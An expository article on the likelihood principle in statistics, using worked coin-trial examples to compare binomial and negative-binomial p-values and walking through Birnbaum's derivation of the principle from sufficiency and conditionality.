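# The likelihood principle: should statistical inference depend only on the relative likelihood?

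## Likelihood, relative likelihood and the ways of judging an inference

The likelihood principle is a claim in the foundations of statistics about what counts as evidence. According to the principle, conclusions about an unknown quantity should depend on an experiment's data only through the likelihood function, which shows how probable each possible value of the quantity would have made the observed data. Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantity and updates it, fits this principle well. P-values and confidence intervals, the standard tools of most scientific papers, do not, because their calculation also takes in results that the experiment could have produced but didn't. Statisticians have debated the principle under that name since 1962 without settling the matter.

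Much of the vocabulary comes from the British statistician Ronald Fisher. *How Ronald Fisher Became a Mathematical Statistician*, a history of his early work, traces likelihood, sufficiency, efficiency and the modern sense of "parameter" to a single memoir he presented to the Royal Society in 1921 and published in 1922.

### Models and likelihoods

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions for the data, one for each possible value of an unknown parameter θ. For a bent coin, θ could be the chance of heads on a toss, and the model gives the probability of every possible result for every θ between 0 and 1. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, use the term more broadly, to mean all the assumptions about how researchers collected and analysed the data and chose what to report. They add that a model should represent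 both the observed data and the data that might have been observed. Two experiments can therefore produce the same data and still have different models.

The likelihood function L(θ) is the probability of the data x under θ, or the probability density if the data are continuous, with x held fixed and θ allowed to vary. Etz (2015) uses the example of a coin that lands heads six times in ten flips. If the coin is fair, the probability of six heads is 210 × 0.5¹⁰, about 0.205. If it has a 0.75 probability of heads, the probability of six heads is 210 × 0.75⁶ × 0.25⁴, about 0.146. Neither number means much alone. The factor 210 counts the orders in which six heads can fall among ten flips. It is the same for every θ, so it cancels when one likelihood is divided by the other. The ratio shows that six heads were 1.4 times as probable with the fair coin as with the biased one.

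The relative likelihood makes this comparison for all values of θ at once, always against the value that fits best:

η(x,θ) = L(θ) / max L

Here max L is the largest likelihood over all values of θ, and the value that attains it is the maximum likelihood estimate. So η equals 1 at the estimate and lies between 0 and 1 everywhere else. Any constant factor in the likelihood cancels in the ratio. For six heads in ten tosses, the estimate is 0.6, and η is 0.82 for a fair coin and 0.58 for a coin with a 0.75 probability of heads.

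### Why a likelihood is not a probability distribution over θ

The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability of the data given that value, not the probability of the value. So "θ = 0.6 has the highest likelihood" does not mean "θ = 0.6 is the most probable value". Greenland and colleagues point out that the way statisticians use the word "likelihood" makes it easy to confuse the two.

Unlike the probabilities of all possible data for a fixed θ, the likelihoods of all possible θ for fixed data need not add up to 1. For example, two heads in two tosses give L(θ) = θ², and the area under that curve between 0 and 1 is 1/3.

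One could divide the likelihood by the area under its curve and call the result a probability distribution. The Indian statistician Debabrata Basu proposed something close to this in 1975 and saw no logical reason against it. Martin (2023), in *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media*, calls the proposal a trap. In his example, a measurement equals θ plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, and the observed value is 7. One hypothesis is that θ lies between 7.7 and 8, and the other is that it lies between 7.7 and 20. After the rescaling, the wide interval gets about three times the probability of the narrow one, even though the values it adds, those between 8 and 20, all fit the measurement worse than any value in the narrow interval. If each interval is instead assigned the highest relative likelihood found inside it, both get 0.78, the value at θ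 = 7.7. Martin traces the point back to Fisher, who wrote in 1930 that the likelihood "does not obey the laws of probability".

The area under the likelihood also depends on the scale used for the parameter, while relative likelihoods do not. For example, a coin's bias can be written equivalently as θ or as the log-odds, log(θ/(1−θ)). *The Bayesian Way* (2025) shows that after a single toss, the area is finite on the θ scale but infinite on the log-odds scale.

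Turning a likelihood into probabilities for θ requires a prior, a probability distribution over θ that represents what someone believes, or is willing to assume, before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to total 1. The result is the posterior, the distribution over θ after seeing the data. Rescaling the likelihood alone, as Basu did, gives the same posterior as a prior that is flat in θ. A prior flat in the log-odds would give a different posterior.

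### Summaries of the data and repeated experiments

A statistic is any quantity computed from the data, such as an average or a count. It is sufficient if, given its value, the probabilities of the remaining details of the data do not depend on θ. Suppose twelve independent trials contain three successes. The successes can fall in 220 orders, all equally probable whatever θ is, so the order adds no information about θ and the count is sufficient. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) gives the usual test, the Fisher–Neyman factorisation. A statistic is sufficient exactly when the likelihood is the product of a factor that involves θ and depends on the data only through the statistic, and a factor without θ.

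An ancillary statistic has a distribution that does not depend on θ. On its own it gives no information about θ, but it can show how precisely θ can be estimated from the rest of the data. *The Bayesian Way* takes an example from the statistician B. L. Welch, in which two readings each fall at random within half a unit of θ. The gap between the readings is ancillary. If the readings are 2 and 1, θ must be 1.5, but if they are equal, θ could be anywhere within half a unit of them.

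The remaining tools all depend on the sampling distribution, the distribution of a statistic over all the outcomes the experiment could have produced. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from what the tested hypothesis predicts as the result obtained, assuming that the hypothesis and the rest of the model are true. A confidence interval contains the values of θ that such a test would not reject. For a 95% interval, these are the values with p-values above 0.05.

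The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in 1934, and he chose the construction for its coverage. Coverage is the probability, before anyone sees the data, that the procedure will give a set containing the true θ. In the long run, a procedure with 95% coverage gives a set containing θ in 95% of repetitions. A particular interval, once computed, does not necessarily have a 95% chance of containing θ, and *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) warns against reading it that way. In Welch's example, someone who uses a 95% procedure centred on the midpoint of the two readings, and sees 2 and 1, has an interval that certainly contains θ, even though the procedure's coverage is only 95%. Among procedures that achieve their stated coverage, the more efficient ones give smaller sets or need less data for the same precision.

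There are two different ways to judge an inference. One is to evaluate how the procedure performs over all the data that could arise, using coverage and error rates. The other is to start from the observed data and evaluate how well each θ accounts for them, using likelihoods or posteriors. In many everyday problems the two approaches give similar numbers, so there is no need to choose between them.

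### Three successes in twelve trials

The standard example of a conflict is usually taken from Lindley and Phillips (1976), *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*. Two researchers study the same process, such as tossing a coin, in which each trial independently succeeds with unknown probability θ. One decides in advance to run twelve trials, and the other decides to continue until the third success. Both observe the same sequence of twelve trials with three successes, the last of them on trial twelve.

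With the number of trials fixed, the number of successes has a binomial distribution. The three successes could have fallen in any of 220 orders, each with probability θ³(1−θ)⁹, so the likelihood is

L(θ) = 220 θ³(1−θ)⁹

With sampling until the third success, the number of trials has a negative binomial distribution. The last trial has to be a success, which leaves two successes to place among the first eleven trials. There are 55 ways to do that, and the likelihood is

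L(θ) = 55 θ³(1−θ)⁹

One curve is four times as high as the other at every θ. Both peak at θ = 3/12 = 0.25, and dividing each by its maximum height makes them identical.

| θ | Likelihood, twelve trials fixed | Likelihood, sampling to third success | Relative likelihood, both designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.258 | 0.065 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.142 | 0.035 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.054 | 0.013 | 0.21 |
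| 0.60 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

Martin gives a formula for the last column that holds for any number of trials n and successes y, under either design: η = (nθ/y)^y × ((n−nθ)/(n−y))^(n−y). For θ = 1/2 this is 2³ × (2/3)⁹ = 4096/19683, or about 0.21. These data are therefore about a fifth as probable under θ = 1/2 as under the best-fitting value of θ.

A Bayesian who uses the same prior for both designs also gets the same posterior from both. With a flat prior on θ, the posterior probability that θ is at least 1/2 is 4.6% for either researcher's data.

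We now test θ = 1/2 against the alternative θ < 1/2. If θ = 1/2, all 4,096 possible sequences of twelve trials are equally probable, so we can find the p-values by counting sequences.

For the researcher who fixed twelve trials, a low number of successes is evidence against θ = 1/2. Zero, one, two or three successes are at least as extreme as the actual result, and 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 of the 4096 possible sequences produce them. The p-value is 299/4096, or 7.3%.

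For the researcher who waited for the third success, a long wait is evidence against θ = 1/2. The results at least as extreme are those in which the third success comes on trial 12 or later. This happens exactly when the first eleven trials contain at most two successes, which is true of 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences. The p-value is therefore 67/2048, or 3.3%.

At the customary 5% threshold, one researcher rejects θ = 1/2 and the other does not. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for θ is 0.53 when the number of trials is fixed at twelve and 0.47 when sampling continues to the third success, so only the first interval includes 1/2. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives a larger example from particle physics, in which ten out of a hundred events pass a selection and the two designs again give slightly different intervals.

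*The Bayesian Way*, which works through the same numbers, correctly attributes the gap to outcomes nobody observed. The more extreme results do not contribute to the gap, though, because they have the same probability under both designs. These results are zero, one or two successes under one design, and waits of thirteen trials or more under the other. The third success comes after trial twelve if and only if the first twelve trials contain at most two successes, so the probability is 79/4096, or 1.9%, in both cases.

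The two p-values differ only in how they treat sequences with exactly three successes in twelve trials. If the number of trials is fixed, all 220 of these sequences count towards the p-value. If sampling stops at the third success, only the 55 that end in a success count. The other 165 end in a failure, so a researcher who stops at the third success would have stopped earlier and could not have recorded them. These 165 sequences, none of which occurred in either laboratory, have a total probability of 165/4096, or 4.0%, which is the difference between the p-values of 7.3% and 3.3%.

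Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, disputes that the two likelihoods are comparable, arguing that a likelihood is a function on a family of distributions and that θ only labels the members of the family. The binomial family spreads its probability over the counts 0 to 12, while the negative binomial family spreads it over waiting times with no upper limit. On this view the families share only a label, so calling their likelihoods proportional is like treating fifty Canadian dollars and fifty US dollars as the same sum. The analogy seems a poor fit here, because θ is also a physical feature of the process, the chance that a trial succeeds, and both researchers were trying to learn about it.

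There are still reasons to consider the plan. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, counts the choice of a stopping time among the decisions that shape a dataset before any analyst sees it. An error rate also can't be defined without specifying what else could have happened. But the two researchers observed the same twelve outcomes of the same process in the same order, and they differ only in what they would have done if the outcomes had been different. Should that difference change what either of them concludes about θ?

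## What the likelihood principle says

According to the likelihood principle, the two researchers have the same evidence about θ, whatever each of them had planned to do. The full statement covers any two experiments, E₁ and E₂, with the same unknown parameter θ. Let f₁(x₁; θ) be the probability (or density) of outcome x₁ in the first experiment, and f₂(x₂; θ) that of outcome x₂ in the second. Suppose that, for some positive number c,

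f₁(x₁; θ) = c × f₂(x₂; θ) for every possible θ

Then the two outcomes carry the same evidence about θ:

Ev(E₁, x₁) = Ev(E₂, x₂)

The number c can depend on the two outcomes but not on θ. For three successes in twelve trials, c is 220/55, or 4. Ev is short for "evidential meaning", a term from the statistician Allan Birnbaum, who stated the principle in roughly this form in 1962. Birnbaum also described it informally as "the irrelevance of outcomes not actually observed" (Giere, 1977, *Allan Birnbaum's Conception of Statistical Evidence*).

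The likelihood principle applies to two experiments only if they concern the same unknown quantity. Using the same symbol in both is not enough. Three heads in twelve tosses of one coin and three heads in twelve tosses of another give identical likelihood curves, but each result is evidence about its own coin.

The likelihoods must also be proportional at every value of θ under consideration. One head in two tosses has the likelihood 2θ(1−θ), and two heads in four tosses has the likelihood 6θ²(1−θ)². Each result is as probable with θ = 0.4 as with θ = 0.6, so the two results would be equivalent under the principle if those were the only possible values. They are not equivalent if θ can be anything between 0 and 1, because two heads in four tosses are 7.7 times as probable with θ = 0.5 as with θ = 0.1, while the ratio for one head in two tosses is 2.8.

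### Two experiments with three outcomes

In their book-length defence, *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) use an example with two experiments that look much less alike than two ways of tossing a coin. The parameter θ is either 0 or 1, and each experiment has three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | First experiment, θ = 0 | First experiment, θ = 1 | Second experiment, θ = 0 | Second experiment, θ = 1 | Likelihood ratio, θ = 0 to θ = 1 (both) |
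|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.026 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.73 | 0.803 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.01 | 0.171 | 0.058 |

If both experiments give outcome 1, the likelihoods are (0.90, 0.09) in the first and (0.26, 0.026) in the second. Each likelihood in the first pair is about 3.5 times the matching one in the second, so the evidence is the same under the principle. The same holds if both give outcome 2 or both give outcome 3.

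The error rates of the two experiments are very different. Suppose we use the rule "decide on θ = 0 after outcome 1, and on θ = 1 otherwise". If θ = 0, this rule is wrong 10% of the time in the first experiment and 74% of the time in the second. If θ = 1, it is wrong 9% of the time in the first and 2.6% of the time in the second. The p-values differ too. If we test θ = 1, outcome 1 is the most extreme result, and its p-value is 9% in the first experiment and 2.6% in the second, so only the second researcher rejects θ = 1 at the 5% threshold.

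Outcome 1 is rarer in the second experiment by the same factor under both hypotheses, so its rarity doesn't favour either of them. The second experiment seems worse because it usually gives outcome 2, which hardly distinguishes the hypotheses, but someone who has seen outcome 1 knows that outcome 2 didn't occur. In this example, at least, the likelihood principle gives the more natural account of the evidence.

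### The weak and strong forms

The principle is much less controversial when both outcomes come from the same experiment. *A perfect time to binge read the strong likelihood principle* (2020) notes that this weak form "just boils down to sufficiency". The Fisher–Neyman factorisation implies that two outcomes with the same value of a sufficient statistic have proportional likelihoods. Conversely, the shape of the likelihood function is itself a sufficient statistic, and outcomes with proportional likelihoods share its value. The weak form and the sufficiency principle therefore treat the same outcomes as equivalent.

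P-values can satisfy the weak form. If a researcher fixes the number of trials at twelve and bases the test on the number of successes, all 220 sequences with three successes get the same p-value of 7.3%. The strong form also covers outcomes of different experiments, and p-values violate it here because the other researcher gets 3.3%. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, attributes such violations to the sampling distribution. When statisticians argue about "the likelihood principle", they nearly always mean the strong form.

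Suppose one assistant records the whole sequence of twelve trials and another records only the number of successes. Formally, these are different experiments with different sets of outcomes, and their likelihoods differ by a factor of 220. The University of Bath's lecture notes *Principles for Statistical Inference* derive the equivalence of the two records, which they call the "strong sufficiency principle", from the strong likelihood principle. Many statisticians who reject the likelihood principle would still agree that the two assistants have the same evidence about θ.

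### What the principle leaves open

The likelihood principle specifies when two bodies of evidence are equal, but not how to measure evidence or what to conclude about θ. In the three-outcome example, a perverse statistician could always choose the value of θ with the lower likelihood and still obey the principle, because outcomes with proportional likelihoods would always lead to the same choice. A statistician who ignored the data altogether would also obey it.

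The law of likelihood rules out the perverse statistician, because it says that outcome 1 favours θ = 0 over θ = 1 and that the ratio of 10 measures the strength of the evidence. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the law in 1965. Fletcher (2013), in *Model Verification and the Likelihood Principle*, warns that some philosophers have used "likelihood principle" to mean the law of likelihood, which is a separate claim. The two are related because proportional likelihood functions give the same ratio for every pair of values of θ. Anyone who thinks these ratios contain all the evidence must therefore accept the likelihood principle, but one can accept the principle and measure evidence in some other way.

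The maximum likelihood estimate satisfies the principle, because proportional likelihood functions peak at the same value of θ. But data sets that give the same estimate do not necessarily provide the same evidence. For example, 3 successes in 12 trials and 30 in 120 both give an estimate of 0.25, but the relative likelihood of θ = 1/2 is 0.21 in the first case and about 0.00000015 in the second.

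Some standards statisticians use to judge estimates conflict with the principle. For example, an estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible outcomes equals θ. If the number of trials is fixed at twelve and three succeed, the unbiased estimate is 3/12, or 0.25. If sampling instead continues until the third success, and that comes on the twelfth trial, the unbiased estimate is 2/11, or 0.18. Reid and Cox (2015), in *On Some Principles of Statistical Inference*, read the principle as excluding any use of the sampling distribution of the maximum likelihood estimate.

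Bayesian updating with the same prior for both experiments satisfies the principle, because the constant c cancels when the posterior is normalized. But the principle doesn't require a prior, and some Bayesian methods violate it. Goldstein, in *Statistical inference*, gives the example of Jeffreys priors, which depend on the experiment's sampling model. For three successes in twelve trials, the Jeffreys prior gives a posterior mean for θ of 0.27 if the number of trials was fixed and 0.24 if sampling continued until the third success.

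### The model, the design and the unknowns

The principle takes the statistical model as given. Birnbaum limited his argument to "models whose adequacy is postulated and is not in question". In the published discussion, as Fletcher recounts, Irwin Bross objected that a model's adequacy is always in question, and Oscar Kempthorne argued that no real situation ever has an adequate model. George Box replied that an idealised model is legitimate if it has passed suitable checks.

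But checking the model raises a difficulty for the likelihood principle, because the checks can depend on data that were not observed. Suppose a researcher fixes twelve trials in advance and gets three successes, all in a row. If the trials are independent with a constant θ, this happens in only 10 of the 220 possible orders, or 4.5%, whatever θ is. The researcher might reasonably suspect that the trials are not independent. Reid and Cox describe this approach, in which the sufficient statistic provides the inference about θ and the rest of the data tests the model. However, the 4.5% is a p-value, and it counts nine other orders that did not occur.

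Fletcher argues that this leaves defenders of the principle with two unattractive options. If the principle applies to model checking, it forbids some checks for which nobody has a general substitute. If it doesn't, an assessment of evidence that follows the principle leaves out how well the model has performed in tests.

Berger and Wolpert prefer to compare the model with explicit alternatives. For example, one could let the chance of success depend on whether the previous trial succeeded. The model would then have two parameters, the order of the results would affect the likelihood, and the principle would apply to the larger model. Fletcher objects that such a comparison can show which of the listed models fits best, but not whether any of them fits well. Box made the same point by saying that the next man he met in the street might be a million times more likely to be called John Smith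 than Jeremiah Hezekiah Bramblebottom, but that this told him little about his chance of meeting a John Smith. Fletcher's objection seems right, and it means that the principle covers the evidence about θ within a model, not everything one can learn from the data.

The principle also doesn't govern the choice of an experiment. Before the data exist, there is no likelihood function to compare, and a planner has to consider every outcome that might occur. In the three-outcome example, the planner should choose the first experiment because it gives the nearly useless outcome 2 only about 5% of the time, while the second gives it at least 73% of the time. A planner can prefer the first experiment and still hold that outcome 1 means the same in both.

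θ must also include every unknown that matters. Berger and Wolpert define it to cover all unknown features of the probability distribution, even those of no interest in themselves. Suppose three temperature readings are 9, 10 and 11 degrees, and another three are 5, 10 and 15. If the errors are normally distributed with a known variance, the two sets have proportional likelihoods for the temperature because their averages are equal. If the variance is unknown, θ must include it, and the likelihoods are no longer proportional. For predictions, θ must also include the quantities still to be observed. In addition, the choice of experiment must not itself carry information about θ.

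### Evidence and methods

A statistician could accept everything so far and still use p-values. Gandenberger's *Evidential Meaning and Methods of Inference* distinguishes two claims that are often given the same name. The evidential likelihood principle is the one stated above. The methodological likelihood principle is the rule that statisticians should not use a method that can give different conclusions from outcomes with the same likelihood function, unless the prior probabilities or the stakes differ.

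Getting from the first claim to the second requires a further premise, which Gandenberger calls the Evidential Equivalence Norm. It prohibits methods that can draw different conclusions from equivalent evidence. Gandenberger accepts the evidential principle but thinks the norm needs a defence, even though it sounds obvious and resembles David Hume's remark that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. He thinks a rule about methods is justified only if it helps people achieve their aims. His example is the search for the Higgs boson, where physicists had no reasonable basis for choosing a prior and a conventional hypothesis test may have served them better.

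The three-outcome example shows how someone can accept one of the two claims without the other. A regulator might promise to miss no more than 5% of the cases in which θ = 1. The rule that decides on θ = 0 after outcome 1 misses 9% of these cases in the first experiment and 2.6% in the second. The regulator can therefore allow the rule for the second experiment but not the first, while agreeing that outcome 1 is equally good evidence in both. *Blogging Birnbaum's Proof* (Gandenberger and Hennig, 2013) includes a similar defence of frequentist methods, which statisticians justify by their long-run error rates.

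This defence gives up the claim that frequentist methods track the evidential meaning of data. Gandenberger's *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* argues that the evidential principle refutes that claim. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson could give it up because in 1933 they justified their tests as decision rules with good long-run performance, but a scientist who reports a p-value of 3.3% as stronger evidence than one of 7.3% relies on it.

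Some textbook treatments remove the distinction through their definition of Ev. The University of Bath notes define Ev as the inference the statistician makes, such as a 95% confidence interval. Under this definition, the likelihood principle is already a rule about methods. Gandenberger replies that the premises of Birnbaum's argument then become rules about methods too, and someone has to show that following them serves a purpose.

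### From Fisher to Berger and Wolpert

Fisher came close to stating the principle in a 1956 book, though he had also done much to popularise significance tests, which violate it. The British statistician George Barnard claimed the principle as his own in the discussion of Birnbaum's paper. Giere names Barnard, "and perhaps Fisher", as its most notable advocates outside the Bayesian school. The name first appeared in print in 1962, in publications by Barnard, Birnbaum and the American Bayesian Leonard Savage, some written with colleagues.

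Birnbaum presented his paper in December 1961 at a special meeting of the American Statistical Association. He argued that the likelihood principle follows from sufficiency and conditionality, which many non-Bayesian statisticians already accepted. Savage called the paper "a landmark in statistics". He said that he had come to take Bayesian statistics seriously only through the likelihood principle, and he thought others should take the same step.

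Giere reports that by 1964 Birnbaum no longer considered the likelihood principle an adequate account of evidence. Birnbaum also wanted a guarantee that strong evidence against the true value of θ would be improbable, and he concluded that this requirement was incompatible with conditionality. In 1969 the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards defended likelihood in *Nature* and cited Birnbaum with approval. Birnbaum wrote to the journal that he was "not now" among the modern exponents of likelihood, and he crossed out "now" in the copies of the letter he circulated himself.

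Edwards expanded his case in a 1972 book, *Likelihood*, in which he measures support by likelihoods without prior probabilities. Hacking had argued for a similar approach in 1965, but he expressed doubts when he reviewed Edwards's book, according to *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* (2015). Basu took up the principle in 1975 and helped simplify Birnbaum's argument. He held that two outcomes carry equal evidence if, other things being equal, they warrant the same inference.

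Berger and Wolpert extended the principle beyond discrete data and argued that the best way to follow it is a Bayesian analysis that allows for uncertainty about the prior. They acknowledged that most statisticians ignored the principle, partly because its consequences seemed absurd. Reid and Cox later judged the strong form "wanting" because so much applied work relies on the sampling distributions of estimates and likelihood ratios. Widespread use is some evidence that these methods work, but Berger and Wolpert had already granted that most classical procedures work very well much of the time. They thought many of these procedures could be justified without appealing to outcomes that did not occur.

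## Birnbaum's derivation from sufficiency and conditionality

In 1962 Birnbaum argued that the likelihood principle follows from sufficiency and conditionality, two principles that statisticians who used p-values and confidence intervals already accepted. If he was right, they could not reject the likelihood principle without giving up at least one of the other two. Sufficiency lets a statistician ignore details of the data that have nothing to do with θ, and conditionality lets them ignore experiments that nobody performed. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, calls the result "highly paradoxical", because many frequentists find both premises natural, but accepting the conclusion means ignoring how a procedure would perform in repeated sampling.

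The likelihood principle conflicts with even basic parts of ordinary statistical practice. In a 1968 passage that Mayo quotes, Birnbaum wrote that the principle is incompatible in general even with the standard error of an estimate, which measures how much the estimate varies across repeated samples.

### Cox's two instruments

The best-known argument for conditionality comes from the statistician David Cox. In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958), he imagined a random device that chooses between two ways of measuring θ, one much more precise than the other. The researcher knows which one the device chose.

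Say the device is a fair coin. Both instruments give readings normally distributed around θ, but the good one has a standard deviation of 1 and the poor one has a standard deviation of 10. The researcher takes a single reading and reports it plus or minus 16.4 with either instrument. With the poor instrument, this interval contains θ 90% of the time. With the good one, it practically always does, because a miss would require an error of more than sixteen standard deviations. The average coverage over the coin toss is 95%, so this is a valid 95% confidence procedure.

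But the researcher knows which instrument produced the reading. If it was the poor one, 90% seems a more appropriate figure than 95%, and if it was the good one, the interval is far too wide. The solution is to use ±1.96 with the good instrument and ±19.6 with the poor one, which gives 95% coverage with each.

The problem remains even if the width can vary with the instrument. Suppose a frequentist wants intervals centred on the reading to be as short as possible on average, while keeping 95% coverage over both instruments together. The best choice is about ±2.7 with the good instrument and ±16.8 with the poor one, which reduces the average half-width from 10.8 to 9.7. Coverage is then over 99% with the good instrument and about 91% with the poor one, where extra coverage requires much more width. Minimising the average width therefore produces intervals whose stated coverage is wrong for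 both instruments.

Cox made the point with a test of θ = 0 against a positive value of θ, at the 5% level. With the standard deviations above, a test that treats each instrument separately rejects θ = 0 if the reading exceeds 1.64 on the good instrument or 16.4 on the poor one. The most powerful test over both instruments uses thresholds of about 5 and 12.8. If θ is 10, the separate tests detect this 63% of the time on average, and the combined test 69%.

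Suppose the poor instrument gives a reading of 14. The combined test rejects θ = 0 and the separate test doesn't. They differ only because the coin could have picked the good instrument. Cox accepted the combined test for someone who wants a rule with certain long-run properties, though he doubted that those properties were sensible to want here. He wrote that the combined test is "surely no good" for someone who wants to know what the data show.

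Gandenberger adds a story about two laboratory colleagues. John owns a good thermometer. His colleague wins the use of an equally good one for the day in a coin toss, and would otherwise have had to use a poor one. They measure indistinguishable samples and get the same reading, say 2 degrees above freezing. With the thresholds above, John's result is significant because it exceeds 1.64, but his colleague's isn't because the threshold after a coin toss is 5, so John objects to his colleague's plans to publish. But suppose John won his own thermometer ten years ago in a bet that he had an even chance of losing. By his own reasoning, his result is no longer significant either. Nearly every experiment probably has some chance event like this in its history, and nobody could list them all. This consequence seems too strong for anyone who wants a p-value to measure evidence to accept.

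Not all frequentists think one should always condition. Mayo quotes a standard textbook by Erich Lehmann and Joseph Romano, in which the choice between the two calculations "depends on the context". According to Error Statistics' *67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2025), Lehmann thought average performance might matter in some cases of acceptance sampling, where an inspector passes or rejects batches of goods, but that in science conditioning should take precedence over average power. The post also reports that some people think Cox's example caused "a subtle earthquake" in the foundations of statistics.

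Researchers often condition without noticing it. According to the University of Bath notes, sample size often depends partly on chance, yet analysts nearly always treat it as fixed in advance. Berger and Wolpert note that in regression, which relates an outcome to other measured variables, analysts commonly take the observed values of those variables as given rather than averaging over the values they might have had.

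Birnbaum stated the principle for what he called a mixture experiment, which has two stages. First, a random process with known probabilities that do not depend on θ selects one of several component experiments. Then the researcher performs that component. If E* is the mixture, and the process selects experiment Eᵢ, which gives outcome xᵢ, the conditionality principle is

Ev(E*, (i, xᵢ)) = Ev(Eᵢ, xᵢ)

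The outcome has the same evidential meaning as if the researcher had simply performed Eᵢ. Birnbaum's wording also covers experiments that are only mathematically equivalent to a mixture, but Gandenberger notes that the proof doesn't need this extension.

### Why details beyond a sufficient statistic seem irrelevant

Suppose a researcher runs twelve trials, gets three successes, and loses the record of their order. Someone who knows only the count can pick one of the 220 possible orders at random. If the model is right, the reconstructed sequence has the same probability distribution as a real one, whatever θ is. The real order therefore can't contain any information about θ that the invented order lacks.

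Birnbaum's sufficiency principle compares an experiment E with a reduced experiment E′, in which the researcher records only the value of a sufficient statistic t. For every outcome x,

Ev(E, x) = Ev(E′, t(x))

It follows that two outcomes of E with the same value of t carry the same evidence. Durbin (1970), in *On Birnbaum's Theorem on the Relation between Sufficiency, Conditionality and Likelihood*, points out that a researcher could keep only the minimal sufficient statistic, which condenses the data as far as possible, and destroy the rest of the record without affecting the evidence.

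Frequentists also rely on sufficiency when they refuse to use a random number to decide a test. With twelve trials, rejecting θ = 1/2 after two or fewer successes gives an error rate of 1.9%, and rejecting after three or fewer gives 7.3%. The Neyman–Pearson way to get exactly 5% is to reject after two or fewer successes and, after exactly three, to use a random device that rejects 57% of the time. Two researchers with identical data could then reach opposite conclusions. Most statisticians won't use such tests, and Birnbaum took their refusal as an expression of sufficiency.

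### The proof

Birnbaum described conditionality informally as "the irrelevance of (component) experiments not actually performed". The likelihood principle, he said, makes unobserved outcomes irrelevant too, which looks like a much bigger step. As Berger and Wolpert observe, one could try to accept conditionality but not the likelihood principle, by conditioning on the coin toss and then using ordinary error rates for the experiment performed. The proof is meant to show that anyone who also accepts sufficiency cannot take this position.

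Birnbaum didn't define evidential meaning. He wrote that its essential properties "remain to be clarified". His two premises give only conditions under which it is the same in two cases, which is all the proof requires.

Take two experiments, E₁ and E₂, with the same unknown θ, and suppose that outcome x₁ of the first and outcome x₂ of the second have proportional likelihoods:

f₁(x₁; θ) = c × f₂(x₂; θ) for every θ

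In the running example, x₁ is three successes when the number of trials is fixed at twelve, x₂ is the third success occurring on trial twelve, and c is 220/55, or 4.

The proof uses a hypothetical mixture experiment, E*, in which a fair coin decides which of the two experiments to perform. An outcome of E* consists of the experiment's number and its result, and its probability is half that of the same result in that experiment alone. So (1, x₁) has probability 110 θ³(1−θ)⁹, and (2, x₂) has probability 27.5 θ³(1−θ)⁹.

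The proof defines a statistic T that takes the same value, "merged", for (1, x₁) and (2, x₂), and reports every other outcome of E* in full. For example, T might show that the researcher fixed twelve trials and got five successes, or that the third success came on trial nine. But if T is "merged", it shows only that there were three successes in twelve trials, not which plan the researcher followed.

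**Show that T is sufficient.** Given the value of T, the probabilities of any remaining details must not depend on θ. If T isn't "merged", there are no remaining details. If it is, the only missing detail is which experiment the researcher performed, and the probability that it was E₁ is

½f₁(x₁; θ) / [½f₁(x₁; θ) + ½f₂(x₂; θ)] = c/(1+c)

Because the likelihoods are proportional, θ cancels. In the example the answer is 220/275, or 0.8.

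| θ | Probability of (1, x₁) | Probability of (2, x₂) | Chance that E₁ was run, given "merged" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0426 | 0.0107 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.1291 | 0.0323 | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.0269 | 0.0067 | 0.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.0062 | 0.0016 | 0.8 |

The merged outcome is more probable for some values of θ than for others, so it is evidence about θ. But once we know it occurred, we learn nothing more about θ by finding out which experiment produced it.

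This wouldn't work for outcomes whose likelihoods are not proportional. Suppose we merged three successes in twelve fixed trials with a third success on trial ten. The chance that the researcher had fixed the number of trials would then be 83% if θ = 0.1 but 60% if θ = 0.5. Knowing which experiment was run would therefore give evidence about θ, so a statistic that omitted it would not be sufficient.

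**Apply sufficiency.** The outcomes (1, x₁) and (2, x₂) belong to the same experiment, E*, and give the same value of a sufficient statistic. Therefore

Ev(E*, (1, x₁)) = Ev(E*, (2, x₂))

**Apply conditionality twice.** The coin has nothing to do with θ, so each outcome of the mixture carries the same evidence as the corresponding outcome of the experiment performed alone:

Ev(E*, (1, x₁)) = Ev(E₁, x₁)

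Ev(E*, (2, x₂)) = Ev(E₂, x₂)

**Chain the equalities.** Putting the three together gives

Ev(E₁, x₁) = Ev(E*, (1, x₁)) = Ev(E*, (2, x₂)) = Ev(E₂, x₂)

The first and last terms are equal, and neither involves the mixture. Three successes in a fixed total of twelve trials therefore carry the same evidence about θ as a third success on trial twelve. The same steps work for any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods, so any such pair carries the same evidence about θ, as the likelihood principle states.

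The calculation assumes that individual outcomes have positive probabilities, as they do when the data are counts. Gandenberger doesn't consider this a serious restriction, because real instruments have finite precision and continuous data are an idealisation.

### What happens to a p-value in the mixture

The mixture also shows exactly where p-values conflict with the premises. Suppose the coin really was tossed and the result was "merged". A researcher who conditions on the coin reports a p-value of 7.3% if the number of trials was fixed and 3.3% if it wasn't. This respects conditionality but violates sufficiency, because two outcomes of E* with the same value of T get different p-values.

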